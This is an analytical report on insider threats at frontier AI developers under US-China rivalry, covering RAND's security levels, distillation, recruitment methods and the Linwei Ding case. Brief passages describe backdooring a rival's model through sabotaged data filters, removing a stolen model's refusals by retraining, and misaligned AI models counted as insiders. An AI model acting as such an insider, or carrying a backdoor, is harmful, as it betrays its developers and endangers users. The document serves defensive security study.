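# Insider threats at AI developers under state rivalry, and how zero-trust security would have to be extended

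## What AI developers guard, who counts as an insider, and how attackers are ranked

An insider threat is the danger that employees, contractors or partners with legitimate access to an organisation will use that access to do harm. The risk is especially serious for AI developers, meaning the companies and institutes that train the most capable ("frontier") AI models, because rival firms and foreign states want what they hold and many of their staff have to handle it daily. One remedy is zero trust, a security model in which each access request is decided on current evidence, regardless of whether the user is on the office network or was approved before. There is no single accepted design yet for extending zero trust to training infrastructure, to the knowledge in researchers' heads or to AI agents that work through staff accounts. Any such design has to start by identifying what a developer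 could lose.

### What a developer can lose

The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has a copy can run the model and alter it. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND concentrated on them because training a model costs far more than running it. OpenAI's GPT-4 cost an estimated $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a model of that kind cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). A thief pays only the running cost. The thief also needs the architecture, the layout of the network, but may be able to work it out from the weights. The developer can't monitor what the thief asks the stolen model to do, and the thief can use further training to remove the refusals that the developer built in.

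By 2024 the weights of a frontier model took up terabytes, which makes copying them without authorisation easier to notice or block than stealing a document. This helps the defender only if the developer keeps track of every copy. Training produces checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during or after the run, and RAND lists extra, less secure copies of sensitive data as a separate attack route.

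How long stolen weights stay valuable depends on what the thief wants them for. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, that weights stolen by a state competing for economic advantage would lose value as newer models came out, though the theft might still save the state years. Newer models would not make the weights less useful to someone who wants to do something terrible with them.

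Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023, algorithmic progress halved the computing power a language model needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months, a gain of nearly threefold each year. A stolen insight can give the thief part of that gain on every model they train afterwards, although they still have to obtain the chips and data. Insights are held in code, documents, chat threads and people's memories, and some are short enough to leak through a conversation or a glance at a screen, with no file transfer for a monitor to detect.

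An attack on a model's integrity changes the developer's own model, whereas theft leaves it intact. *AI Integrity* (2026) gives the example of data-filtering algorithms, which decide what material a model learns from. An attacker can swap a sound filter for a less accurate one, or tamper with the filter's development so that it never becomes reliable, which lets bad data through to the model. The change may be a few lines of code, and nothing has to leave the network, so a system that watches for outgoing data will miss it. The attacker benefits because the rival's model performs worse or contains a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a chosen input sets off.

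Plans and communications, including release schedules, negotiating positions, security designs and ordinary email, get much less attention in this literature than weights do. The files are small, and copying them can be as easy as forwarding a message. Much of what they reveal is out of date within months, but a stolen mailbox may also hold algorithmic insights, because research discussions run through the same channels. A description of how a developer protects its weights also helps an attacker decide where to focus an attack, which is presumably why RAND's higher levels of protection include restricting the sensitive details of weight security.

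### Who counts as an insider

Paul Martin, a specialist in personnel security at Coventry University, and Sarah Mercer of the Alan Turing Institute define an insider as "a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways". *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) explains that an organisation trusts someone by giving them access to things it values, such as data, infrastructure or its reputation. The insider betrays that trust by exploiting the access, or intending to exploit it, in ways that could cause harm. A researcher who copies a checkpoint to a private drive and then loses their nerve is still an insider, because the definition requires only potential harm.

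The NPSA, the British government's authority on personnel security, long used a definition close to Martin and Mercer's. In 2023 it began to define an insider as anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to or knowledge of an organisation's resources. Martin and Mercer object that this makes literally everyone an insider. They are right that the new definition is less precise, but it has one advantage for an AI developer. It covers people who have left, and researchers who leave take their insights with them.

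AI developers need a definition of an insider that is slightly wider than Martin and Mercer's and much narrower than the NPSA's: someone an organisation has trusted with access who may use it harmfully, whether by intent, under pressure or through carelessness. Including carelessness stretches the ordinary idea of betrayal, but the developer loses the same secret whether a leak is careless or deliberate. Martin and Mercer note that their definition still works with "entity" in place of "person", which would include AI systems that hold staff permissions.

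People become insiders in different ways, which call for different defences. Self-motivated thieves are driven by money, the prospect of a better job elsewhere, a grievance or a cause. Nobody outside directs them, so an intelligence service has no handler to spot. Recruited employees work for someone else, usually after a bribe or an appeal to belief. Martin and Mercer think insiders can do the most harm when a capable outside party, such as a hostile intelligence agency, recruits and directs them. That seems right, because the employee supplies the access and the agency supplies the skill, patience and knowledge of what to look for.

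A coerced employee may not want to help the attacker. RAND's list of attack methods separates extortion from bribery, which is useful in practice because a person under threat may want to report it if they can do so without losing their job. A person placed from outside took the job in order to abuse it, a method RAND calls candidate placement. Hiring is the natural time to catch this person, whereas the thief and the recruit may have been honest when they joined.

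The saboteur damages things instead of stealing them, for example by degrading a data filter or corrupting a training run. This category describes what insiders do rather than how they became a threat, so a saboteur may also be a recruit, a placed candidate or somebody with a grudge.

The remaining type of insider is the careless employee, who intends no harm. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human and organisational weaknesses as highly feasible for attackers at every level to exploit, including amateurs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out staff who reveal information in casual conversation, at conferences or socially, and warn that technical controls alone cannot deal with this.

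An outsider with stolen credentials is easy to confuse with an insider. Such an attacker has an employee's password or device but was never given any trust. The breach of LastPass, a company that makes password-management software, is a borderline case. According to RAND, it began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, a flaw that the vendor had patched more than two years earlier. The intruder was an outsider, but the employee had not installed the patch, so a strict definition could also count the employee as a careless insider. People monitoring the logs may not be able to tell an outsider from an insider, since an intruder using a staff account looks like staff. RAND therefore treats the two problems together and argues that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from attackers who masquerade as them.

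The other is the whistleblower. Martin and Mercer list leaking among the things insiders do, next to espionage and sabotage, and a whistleblower also passes on information the employer wanted to keep secret. Whistleblowing differs from leaking in its purpose, its recipient and how much it discloses. An employee who believes that their company has hidden alarming results from a safety test, and sends those results to a regulator, is whistleblowing, which the law protects in some places. If the employee also attaches the full training recipe to prove that the results are genuine, the motive is the same but the disclosure also contains a leak. The regulator needed the test results but probably not the recipe, which is an algorithmic insight that the developer had good reason to guard. A developer that treats both cases alike will end up punishing the disclosures that the public most needs.

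### RAND's ranking of attackers

Most of the vocabulary for these threats at AI developers comes from the 2024 RAND report. Its team reviewed the written record and interviewed 32 experts from national security, the security industry and AI companies, two of whom specialised in insider threats. From this they compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, in nine categories. The vectors range from routine ones, such as exploiting software that nobody has updated, to extreme ones, such as an armed break-in or a military takeover. The human intelligence category covers bribes and cooperation, extortion, candidate placement, leverage over the organisation as a whole, and access that the organisation itself has approved. Insiders can also carry out attacks from other categories, since someone already in the building can plant a device or misuse a permission.

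RAND then sorted attackers into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, each including the abilities of those below it. Nevo described the resources behind each one to Rodriguez and Harris, and the table gives his approximate figures. Each capacity has a matching Security Level, the protection a system needs to resist it.

| Capacity | Typical attacker | Resources for one operation | Level that should resist it |
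|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy openings | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, and insiders | For syndicates, dozens of people and up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Routine operations of leading state agencies | Hundreds of people, up to $10 million | SL4 |
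| OC5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | Possibly thousands of people and $1 billion | SL5 |

To decide what each level should contain, the team asked experts to rate from 1 to 5 how likely each kind of attacker was to succeed with each vector against an average technology company with only basic protection. A defence generally went into the lowest level whose matching attackers scored above 1 on the attack it was meant to stop. RAND presents the scores as rough averages of opinion. The experts differed widely on the human-intelligence vectors, but they agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk and deserve serious effort.

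Insiders enter the threat model at SL3, the third step of the scale, alongside organised crime. The SL2 benchmark leaves insiders out, even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Nevo explains that SL3 groups insiders with organised crime because both can get past the first line of defence. Insiders are already behind it, and criminal gangs can use software flaws that nobody else has found. Many of the same defences therefore work against both, at a similar cost. Reaching SL3 requires giving fewer people access to the weights, using software interfaces that make copying hard, and having at least two independent layers of security.

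The insiders that SL3 covers, though, are those in the OC3 row, who act more or less alone. Nevo says that OC4 operations use human intelligence as well as hacking, so an employee recruited by a state agency has hundreds of people behind them and belongs higher on the scale. A developer that fully meets SL3 could therefore stop an employee who steals on their own initiative but remain vulnerable to one recruited by a state. RAND's benchmarks fit this reading. SL4 adds a more advanced insider-threat programme and occasional tests of employees' integrity, and SL5 requires supervision of everyone who has physical access to the weights.

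Nevo uses a simple calculation to show the limits of trusting individuals. Suppose the head of a developer is 98 per cent sure that each of 50 employees will not leak the weights, and gives them all full read access. The chance that none of them leaks is 0.98^50, or about 36 per cent, so a leak is more likely than not. With 20 employees, the chance of a leak is still about one in three. The calculation assumes that employees act independently, and its result depends heavily on the 98 per cent figure, which nobody has measured. At 99.9 per cent, the risk for 50 people falls to about 5 per cent. RAND's experts were similarly divided, with some insisting that access must shrink to the low tens of people and others considering such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

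The 2024 scale measures only protection against the theft of weights. It leaves out the poisoning of training data, and therefore much of what a saboteur might do. It also leaves out algorithmic insights, for which RAND needed a separate framework in 2026. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) turns the scale's middle level into 262 controls against organised crime and insiders, designed for developers to put in place within six to twelve months.

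Experts disagree about what it would take to stop the most capable attackers. In 2024, some told RAND that the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others said that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND judged SL5 impossible at the time and expected that reaching it would require help from the national security community. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that only governments have the necessary powers and capabilities, and that private firms lack the incentive to pay for protection that mostly benefits society at large.

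The most detailed attempt to define the top level is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, version 0.1 (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), a preliminary and non-binding draft. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, which began in March 2025 as a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit. The draft covers network, physical, machine, personnel and supply-chain security. It proposes additions to NIST SP 800-53, the American government's general catalogue of security controls, and concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, so that developers could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 if they chose to. It protects more than RAND's scale does, since it also covers research, software and the integrity of models. It classes misaligned AI models as a distinct form of insider threat, though it has no specific measures against them yet.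 Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but contributors do not necessarily endorse the draft. It leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough for SL5 without the government's help.

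## Does rivalry between states and companies raise the insider risk?

The claim that rivalry raises the insider risk depends on four premises. Warnings about spies at AI developers often treat it as obvious, reasoning that more people must be trying to steal the technology because it has become more valuable.

1. States value frontier AI more than they used to, and will spend more to get it.
2. Chip export controls and better defences against hacking have made it relatively cheaper to recruit a person.
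3. States have effective ways to recruit or pressure people who work at AI developers.
4. Competition between developers brings fast hiring, frequent job moves and pressure to put speed before security.

Even if all four are true, they don't quite establish that rivalry raises the insider risk. The expected number of successful insider attacks is the number of attempts multiplied by their average chance of success. Greater demand, cheaper recruitment and good means of pressure would raise the number of attempts, while hurried hiring and weak security would raise the chance of success. But rivalry also gives developers and governments a reason to spend on defence, which lowers that chance. If attempts doubled and the success rate halved, the expected number of successful attacks would stay the same.

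### How much states want frontier AI

In 2023 the intelligence chiefs of the Five Eyes, an alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly warned technology companies at Stanford University that authoritarian states wanted to steal their innovations. Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's MI5, said that people working at the front of technology are of geopolitical interest even if they don't care about geopolitics, according to Albeu's *Sa u kushton spiunazhi gjigantëve të teknologjisë?*. In October 2026 Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that both state-sponsored and commercial espionage against AI companies were happening, as Frudd reported in *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage* (2026). That same month the FBI's director, Kash Patel, called protecting AI secrets "one of our highest counterintelligence priorities",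 in a Wall Street Journal story carried by Mint.

A thief also has a practical reason to prefer AI to other technologies. AI is code, which a thief can quickly put to new uses, whereas someone who steals a chip design still has to build the hardware. Andrew Grotto, a former White House cyber official, made this comparison in Axios' *U.S. AI companies face daunting espionage risks* (2024). The comparison holds, although he leaves out the chips and data that the thief would still need.

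This evidence is limited because it comes mostly from speeches. Officials can say publicly that AI is a priority target, but nobody outside the agencies can see what a foreign service spends on it. Officials also have policies to defend. After the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, on suspicion of hiding a recorder in a meeting room, Clayton presented the arrest as a reason to win the global race. But prosecutors said they had no evidence that Alfozan had acted for a foreign government, according to Key4biz's *Le trappole sessuali nella Silicon Valley sono un problema*, which summarises a New York Times investigation.

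Historical evidence better supports the premise that rivalry raises the insider risk. Between 1987 and 1989, the French foreign intelligence service placed moles at two industry leaders, IBM and Texas Instruments, as Antena 3 recounts in *Cel mai mare pericol pentru giganții tech nu sunt hackerii*. The moles passed trade secrets to Bull, France's struggling national champion in computers. But France was an American ally, so the rivalry that mattered was commercial, and states were using insiders against technology companies long before the present rivalry with China.

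### Whether recruiting has become the cheaper method

The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and advocates of the second premise assume that this pushes China towards theft. A shortage of chips makes algorithmic insights more valuable to a state, because they reduce the computing power each model needs, but it makes stolen weights less valuable, because the thief still needs chips to run the model for many users. Export controls should therefore shift demand from copies of models to know-how, much of which researchers carry in their heads. This favours recruiting people, though for a narrower reason than the premise suggests.

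Greg Pollock of the risk-management company UpGuard told CNN that the high stakes had made human spying prominent again, because the most important information is still what people say to each other in private. Rebecca Krauthamer, who runs the encryption company QuSecure, said instead that the most sophisticated attackers combine methods, using a human source to learn which secrets matter and a cyberattack to take them. If she is right, better network defences might make a recruit less useful, because the recruit's tips would lead to files that the hackers could no longer reach. Pollock and Krauthamer both sell security services, and Antena 3's account of their remarks contains no figures for a shift from hacking to recruiting.

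The premise is better supported by evidence that potential insiders have become easier to approach. Mondaq's *FBI Warns Of Evolving Tactics In Trade Secret Theft And Economic Espionage* describes two methods. Roman Rozhavsky, who heads the FBI's counterintelligence division, says foreign officers use AI-generated personas and online consulting companies to contact Americans. They ask first for something harmless, such as a research paper, then work up to classified or proprietary information. Others take remote jobs under stolen identities, with American accomplices who supply computers or network connections to disguise their real location. An intelligence service that once had to send an officer to meet a target can now contact many targets from abroad. That makes recruiting easier whether or not hacking becomes harder, although Rozhavsky was talking about industries as varied as agriculture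 and manufacturing, not about AI developers in particular.

### Distillation and open weights as alternatives to spying

A rival may not need a spy, because it can use distillation. It sends many prompts to another developer's model, collects the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. The imitator gains some of the stronger model's abilities without the full cost of developing them, and it needs only accounts that can query the model.

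American companies and agencies spent much of 2026 accusing Chinese developers of distilling American models on a huge scale. OpenAI and Anthropic accused firms including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax early in the year, and the White House followed in April, as Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The most detailed accusation came on 8 September in a joint advisory from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the agencies alleged that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly spread their requests over different accounts and platforms.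 CyberScoop reported that the agencies took the scale as a sign that distillation is a critical part of China's industrial policy.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis. Its spokesperson said that distillation is a neutral technique used by companies everywhere, and that some American firms have disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, as Xinhua reported in *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The foreign ministry dismissed the advisory as "unfounded accusations and smears", according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026).

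The two governments are closer on the facts than this exchange suggests. According to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, the American agencies accept distillation as a legitimate research technique but object to its systematic use to extract functions that the owners restrict. The Chinese ministry defends the practice in general. The two sides still dispute its scale and whether breaking a company's terms of use amounts to theft.

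Who is right matters less for insider risk than whether distillation works well enough to make spies unnecessary. The agencies that issued the advisory evidently think it works, since they called it the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy, as quoted in SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, was more doubtful in April, arguing that the abilities of distilled models might not hold up as American companies got better at detecting and blocking the campaigns.

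Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, are an even easier starting point, and China has plenty of developers that can build on them. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* cites a count by the newspaper Nikkei that ten leading Chinese AI companies launched 16 models in September 2026 alone. Companies that productive gain less from a stolen copy of a model than a beginner would, but they are better placed to use a stolen insight.

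The objection therefore holds for released models, because a state that wants their abilities has easier options than recruiting an employee. But an outsider can't distil a model that the developer has not released. An outsider can also learn little from answers to prompts about how the developer filtered its data or which experiments failed, and nothing about its negotiating plans. Distillation is also useless for sabotage. If Kratsios is right that developers will learn to block distillation, the reasoning behind the premise applies again, because closing one easy route makes the remaining ones, including recruitment, relatively more attractive.

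### What a state can offer or threaten

The simplest way to recruit an insider is to pay them. In 2022, a jury convicted a former Twitter employee of spying for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said he took hundreds of thousands of dollars for private data about the kingdom's critics. A job offer can serve the same purpose. According to his indictment, Google engineer Linwei Ding began copying AI files shortly after a Chinese start-up offered to make him its chief technology officer.

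Talent programmes are state-backed schemes that recruit scientists from abroad. Strider, a Utah company that sells screening tools to employers, tracks hundreds of Chinese programmes and claims that they give foreign scientists and professors incentives to steal technology. Kathimerini's *H κινεζική εμπορική κατασκοπεία απειλεί άμεσα τη Σίλικον Βάλεϊ* takes this claim from the Financial Times. The claim needs some care because Strider earns more when employers are worried. Universities and companies everywhere also recruit researchers with posts and grants, and a scheme that does so openly becomes espionage only if the researcher has to bring someone else's secrets.

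Friendship and seduction are another route, and the one for which the evidence comes closest to AI developers. Early in 2026 a woman approached a Google AI engineer at a gym in New York and said she came from a town near his own and shared his love of climbing. He turned down her invitation to dinner, but ran into her near his hotel the next day and reported the coincidence. Google's security team later told him that she was very probably a spy. A member of that team told the New York Times that suspected cases of this kind had nearly doubled in a year, and that many involved AI staff. Without the number of cases, we can't tell whether they rose from five to nine or from fifty to ninety-five. Some of the rise may also reflect more reporting, because Google employees who have heard warnings about such encounters are more likely to report them.

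Pressure on employees through their relatives is plausible but hard to document. In 2024, Axios listed employees "pressured into spying by their authoritarian home countries" among the threats to AI companies, but gave no specific case. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that Anthropic told investors in its filing for a stock-market listing that people had tried to get jobs there under false identities. The company also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure its staff after they join, but did not say that this had happened. Companies list possible dangers in such filings partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence that any pressure has occurred.

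Patriotic appeals are the hardest to assess. A person who acts out of loyalty to a country leaves no payment to trace, and investigators can't treat the lack of a payment as evidence of that loyalty, because doing so would make every employee of a given nationality a suspect.

The objection to this premise is that states can have these means without using them successfully. States have had money, agents and power over citizens' families for as long as there have been AI companies, so these means cannot explain a recent rise in risk. At most, the premise shows that states have the tools to make more attempts if they decide to. Most of these tools don't depend on where the target was born. Any employee can be short of money, and the woman in the gym presented herself as a fellow Californian.

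### What competition between developers adds

In 2024 Axios found that AI start-ups were in a weaker position against spies than Google and Microsoft, which had paid for counter-espionage programmes for years. John Carlin, a lawyer and former Justice Department official who had advised some of the smaller companies, said they "just haven't thought about it at all", and he thought this was especially true of firms whose investors wanted a product quickly. By 2026 the leading AI companies had hired thousands of people in a short time and were holding training sessions on spies, but Aviv Nahum, whose start-up sells insider-risk software, questioned whether their security was keeping up with their hiring.

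Staff also move often between rivals, some of which offer very large sums to recruit them. Meta offered bonuses of $100 million to attract experts, and one company founder claimed to have received an offer of $1.25 billion over four years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval*. OpenAI and Apple have gone to court over claims that poached employees took confidential files, and Elon Musk's xAI has sued an engineer who left for OpenAI.

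It is less clear that this makes a state's work easier. An engineer who carries an insight from one American developer to another harms the first, but a foreign intelligence service gains nothing unless it has a source at one of them. High pay may even make the best-known researchers harder to bribe, since the sums prosecutors described in the Twitter case would hardly tempt someone on a nine-figure package, but it does not protect against bribery of the lower-paid people around them. OpenAI tells its staff to wipe their whiteboards after use in case kitchen or cleaning workers are compromised, which suggests that its security team has considered who in the building might take a bribe.

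Competition can also improve security, because companies don't want to lose secrets to competitors. Google makes engineers do their most sensitive work in rooms where outside phones and computers are forbidden. Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering, told the Wall Street Journal in early 2026 that the company's open environments "will become more constrained". But a company motivated by commercial fear will spend on security only up to the value of its own losses, which don't include the harm that a stolen model could do to everyone else. Of the four premises, this one has the best everyday evidence for its facts (the hiring, the moves, the lawsuits), but there is rather little evidence that these facts lead to successful spying.

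### Rivalry also pays for defence

State rivalry might expose AI developers to more spies, but it has also led governments to offer the developers help. In June 2026 the White House issued a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" AI companies. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, the help on offer includes threat intelligence, joint exercises in which friendly attackers test the defences, assistance with vetting staff, and better physical and cyber security for data centres. Developers have also hired former intelligence officers. These steps fit the expert ranking in *AI Security Priorities*, which put a national strategy for deterring the theft or sabotage of AI first in importance.

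It is unclear how much help has arrived. Participation under NSPM-11 is voluntary. The memorandum also directs the FBI and the intelligence agencies to build "deep, proactive" relationships with AI companies, but according to Government Executive (2026), the purpose is to get new models to national security staff faster, which isn't counterintelligence.

The FBI reassigned nearly a quarter of its agents to immigration enforcement, according to data that Senator Mark Warner obtained from the bureau. Former agents told The Bulwark (*The FBI Spent a Generation Relearning How to Catch Spies*) that specialists on China, Russia and Iran were regularly taking turns on immigration cases. The New York Times found that the Trump administration had also dismantled the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, a joint body of the Justice and Commerce departments that had brought criminal charges in 25 technology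 cases by the end of 2024. The White House replied that counterintelligence arrests rose by 42 per cent in 2025, though the increase could reflect better policing, more spies, or both.

The counter-effect is therefore real, but nobody has measured whether it outweighs the extra attempts. It probably helps most with threats that a developer can't see for itself, such as a foreign intelligence service's interest in a particular employee, and least where competition has already made a company careless about ordinary access.

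### China's controls on its own AI staff

China also fears losing secrets through people. In March 2025 Beijing reportedly advised AI executives not to travel to the United States because it was concerned about data leaks, technology theft and the poaching of talent, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. By May 2026, top AI professionals at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before going abroad, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg story carried by The Straits Times. Officials had long imposed such limits on nuclear scientists, prominent academics and the heads of state firms, but extending them to private companies was new. Officials chose people for their importance to the country rather than their rank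 alone.

In September the government widened its travel curbs again, requiring spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives to get approval even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Separate rules that took effect on 15 September allow exit bans on people whom the authorities consider a danger to China's "industrial or technological security", as The New Indian Express reported in *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). The accounts of the approval system rest on anonymous sources, and the Chinese industry ministry did not respond to Bloomberg's requests for comment, so the number of people affected is unknown.

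These controls are better evidence for the first premise than any speech, because China risks losing talent by imposing them. Bloomberg reported that engineers with global ambitions may leave earlier in their careers, before the rules apply to them, and that Chinese researchers already abroad may decide not to return. A government that accepts this risk must value the knowledge highly. But the controls target lawful departures as much as spying. Chinese officials grew more worried after Meta bought Manus, a start-up that had moved from China to Singapore, for $2 billion. Beijing ordered Meta to undo the purchase and, according to the Financial Times, barred two of Manus's founders from leaving the country during its investigation.

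The family rules also show that officials have a form of pressure that could work on someone abroad. But the rules, as reported, apply to relatives of executives whose work China considers vital to its security, and none of these accounts describes officials using them against the family of a researcher in California.

### Coxon's 90 per cent

Jacob Coxon spent three years on pre-training research (the first and largest stage of training a model) at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He resigned in September 2026 with a public warning about the dangers of the technology. In October he told the podcaster Patrick Bet-David that he was 90 per cent sure China already had spies at both companies.

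Coxon gave weak grounds for his claim. He said that colleagues talked about the subject, sometimes as a joke, and that the companies did not run background checks on staff working on what could be a "superweapon" technology. He named no one, said he did not want a witch-hunt and admitted he was no specialist in security procedures, according to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de OpenAI y Anthropic dijo estar “90% seguro”* (2026). Paul Triolo, an expert on Chinese technology policy, called the claim irresponsible, and World Journal's *Anthropic前研究員警告：中國在美國兩大AI巨頭安插間諜* notes that Coxon offered no evidence for it. Anthropic has since told the Financial Times that it vets its personnel strictly, which is hard to reconcile with what he said about background checks. His 90 per cent estimate is best treated as the opinion of someone who knew the workplaces but would have had no special means of identifying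 a spy.

Coxon's opinion is also less dramatic than it sounds, because it is compatible with almost every employee being honest. If each of a developer's 5,000 staff had the same small, independent chance of working for a foreign service, a chance of about one in 2,200 would make it 90 per cent likely that the company had at least one spy. That probability does not measure what a spy could reach, which matters far more to the developer than whether there is one. It is also not evidence that rivalry has raised the risk, since large technology companies had spies in the 1980s too.

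### What is observed and what is inferred

The statistics that people cite for a growing threat mostly cover more than insiders at AI developers. Companies and individuals filed about 1,500 federal trade-secret lawsuits in the United States in 2025, up 20 per cent on the previous year and the most in at least a decade, according to the data provider Lex Machina. Those suits span every industry and include ordinary disputes between American employers and former staff. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency counted some 2,900 attempts by foreigners in the 2025 fiscal year to get sensitive information or technology from companies and universities with security clearances, about 7 per cent more than the year before, but that count isn't specific to AI or to insiders either.

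Observers can document that governments on both sides treat AI knowledge as strategic and restrict people or spend money accordingly, that people using false identities apply for jobs at Anthropic, and that AI companies hire fast from one another. One insider says Google's staff also report more suspicious approaches than before. Observers can only infer that foreign services have increased their budgets for AI, that they now prefer recruits to hackers, that they press employees through their families, and that hurried hiring has let in more of their recruits. These inferences are reasonable, and together they justify preparing for more attempts.

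The public evidence is not enough to tell whether more attempts succeed. Answering this would require a count of successful insider attacks at AI developers over several years, compared with the number of staff and the defences in place. Most companies would rather stay silent than admit to a breach, as experts told CNN, so court cases are the main evidence available.

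## What the known cases show

Court records describe two people accused of taking secrets from leading American AI developers, Linwei Ding at Google and Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI. A jury has heard the evidence against Ding, but most of the claims about Alfozan come from prosecutors, and he has pleaded not guilty. Less is publicly known about an engineer whom xAI has sued, an intern accused of sabotage at ByteDance, the employees Saudi Arabia recruited at Twitter, and North Koreans who work remotely for American companies under false names. No court has found that a foreign state directed the insider in any of the cases at an AI developer.

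### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Ding as a software engineer in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), the job required him to read confidential material about the chips, the software and the models they supported, and Google gave him authorised access to it.

Ding took designs for the machines that train AI models, but no model weights. The files covered Google's own AI chips (Tensor Processing Units), the systems that link thousands of chips into a supercomputer, the software that assigns work to them, and a custom network card. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that prosecutors told the jury the files let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer. His lawyer replied that Ding had never used,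 transferred or tried to sell the files. The two claims are compatible, because the files could have saved Ding years of work if he had used them.

Accounts of how much the former Google engineer took differ because prosecutors counted different things at different stages. They first alleged that he took more than 500 confidential files and later more than 1,000, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. They eventually counted 1,255 documents totaling about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. But they claimed only 105 of these were trade secrets, Bloomberg Government reported.

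The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* gives the figure of "more than two thousand pages" and describes those pages as containing trade secrets. They are probably the same 105 documents, which would average about 19 pages each. If so, prosecutors treated only one document in twelve, and one page in seven, as a trade secret, and did not try to prove the secrecy of the remaining confidential material.

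This difference may also explain a dispute about Google's security. Ding's lawyers said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents he copied. According to the indictment, Google restricted the trade secrets to staff whose work related to them. Both statements could be true if most of the widely available documents were not among the 105. The law counts something as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to protect it, so the jury evidently thought Google had done so.

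Ding uploaded files to a personal account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. The earliest job emails cited in the indictment are from 13 June 2022, about three weeks after the first upload, and came from the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company. Rongshu offered him the post of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and shares. The emails referred to an offer already made, so Rongshu may have approached him earlier, but the dates don't show that the approach prompted the copying. Ding then spent five months in China and took part in Rongshu's investor meetings while still employed by Google. By the end of May 2023 he was running his own start-up, Shanghai Zhisuan. He didn't tell Google about either company.

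Google's systems logged transfers of this kind, but the company did not discover the main theft until about 29 December 2023, 19 months after it began. It had caught a later batch of files, which Ding uploaded to a second personal account on 2 December, much faster. A Google investigator questioned him within six days. Ding said he wanted a record of his work and had no intention of leaving, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Six days later, he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January.

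Google learned from news outside the company that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing in November. It suspended his access, searched his network activity history and found the earlier uploads, nine days before his flight. McConnell (2026), in *When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat*, an article for the law firm BakerHostetler, draws a lesson from the case about early detection and rapid reporting. Google did report Ding quickly once it knew. But it detected only the December files early, and if Ding had not sought investors in public, he might have left the country before anyone looked at the earlier uploads.

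Prosecutors charged Ding with economic espionage as well as theft. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, though the government need not have asked for it. The indictment relied on Ding's own documents: a presentation that cited Chinese AI policies, an application to a state-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, and a company memo about selling services to state agencies and universities. All three dated from November and December 2023, at least six months after the main uploads ended.

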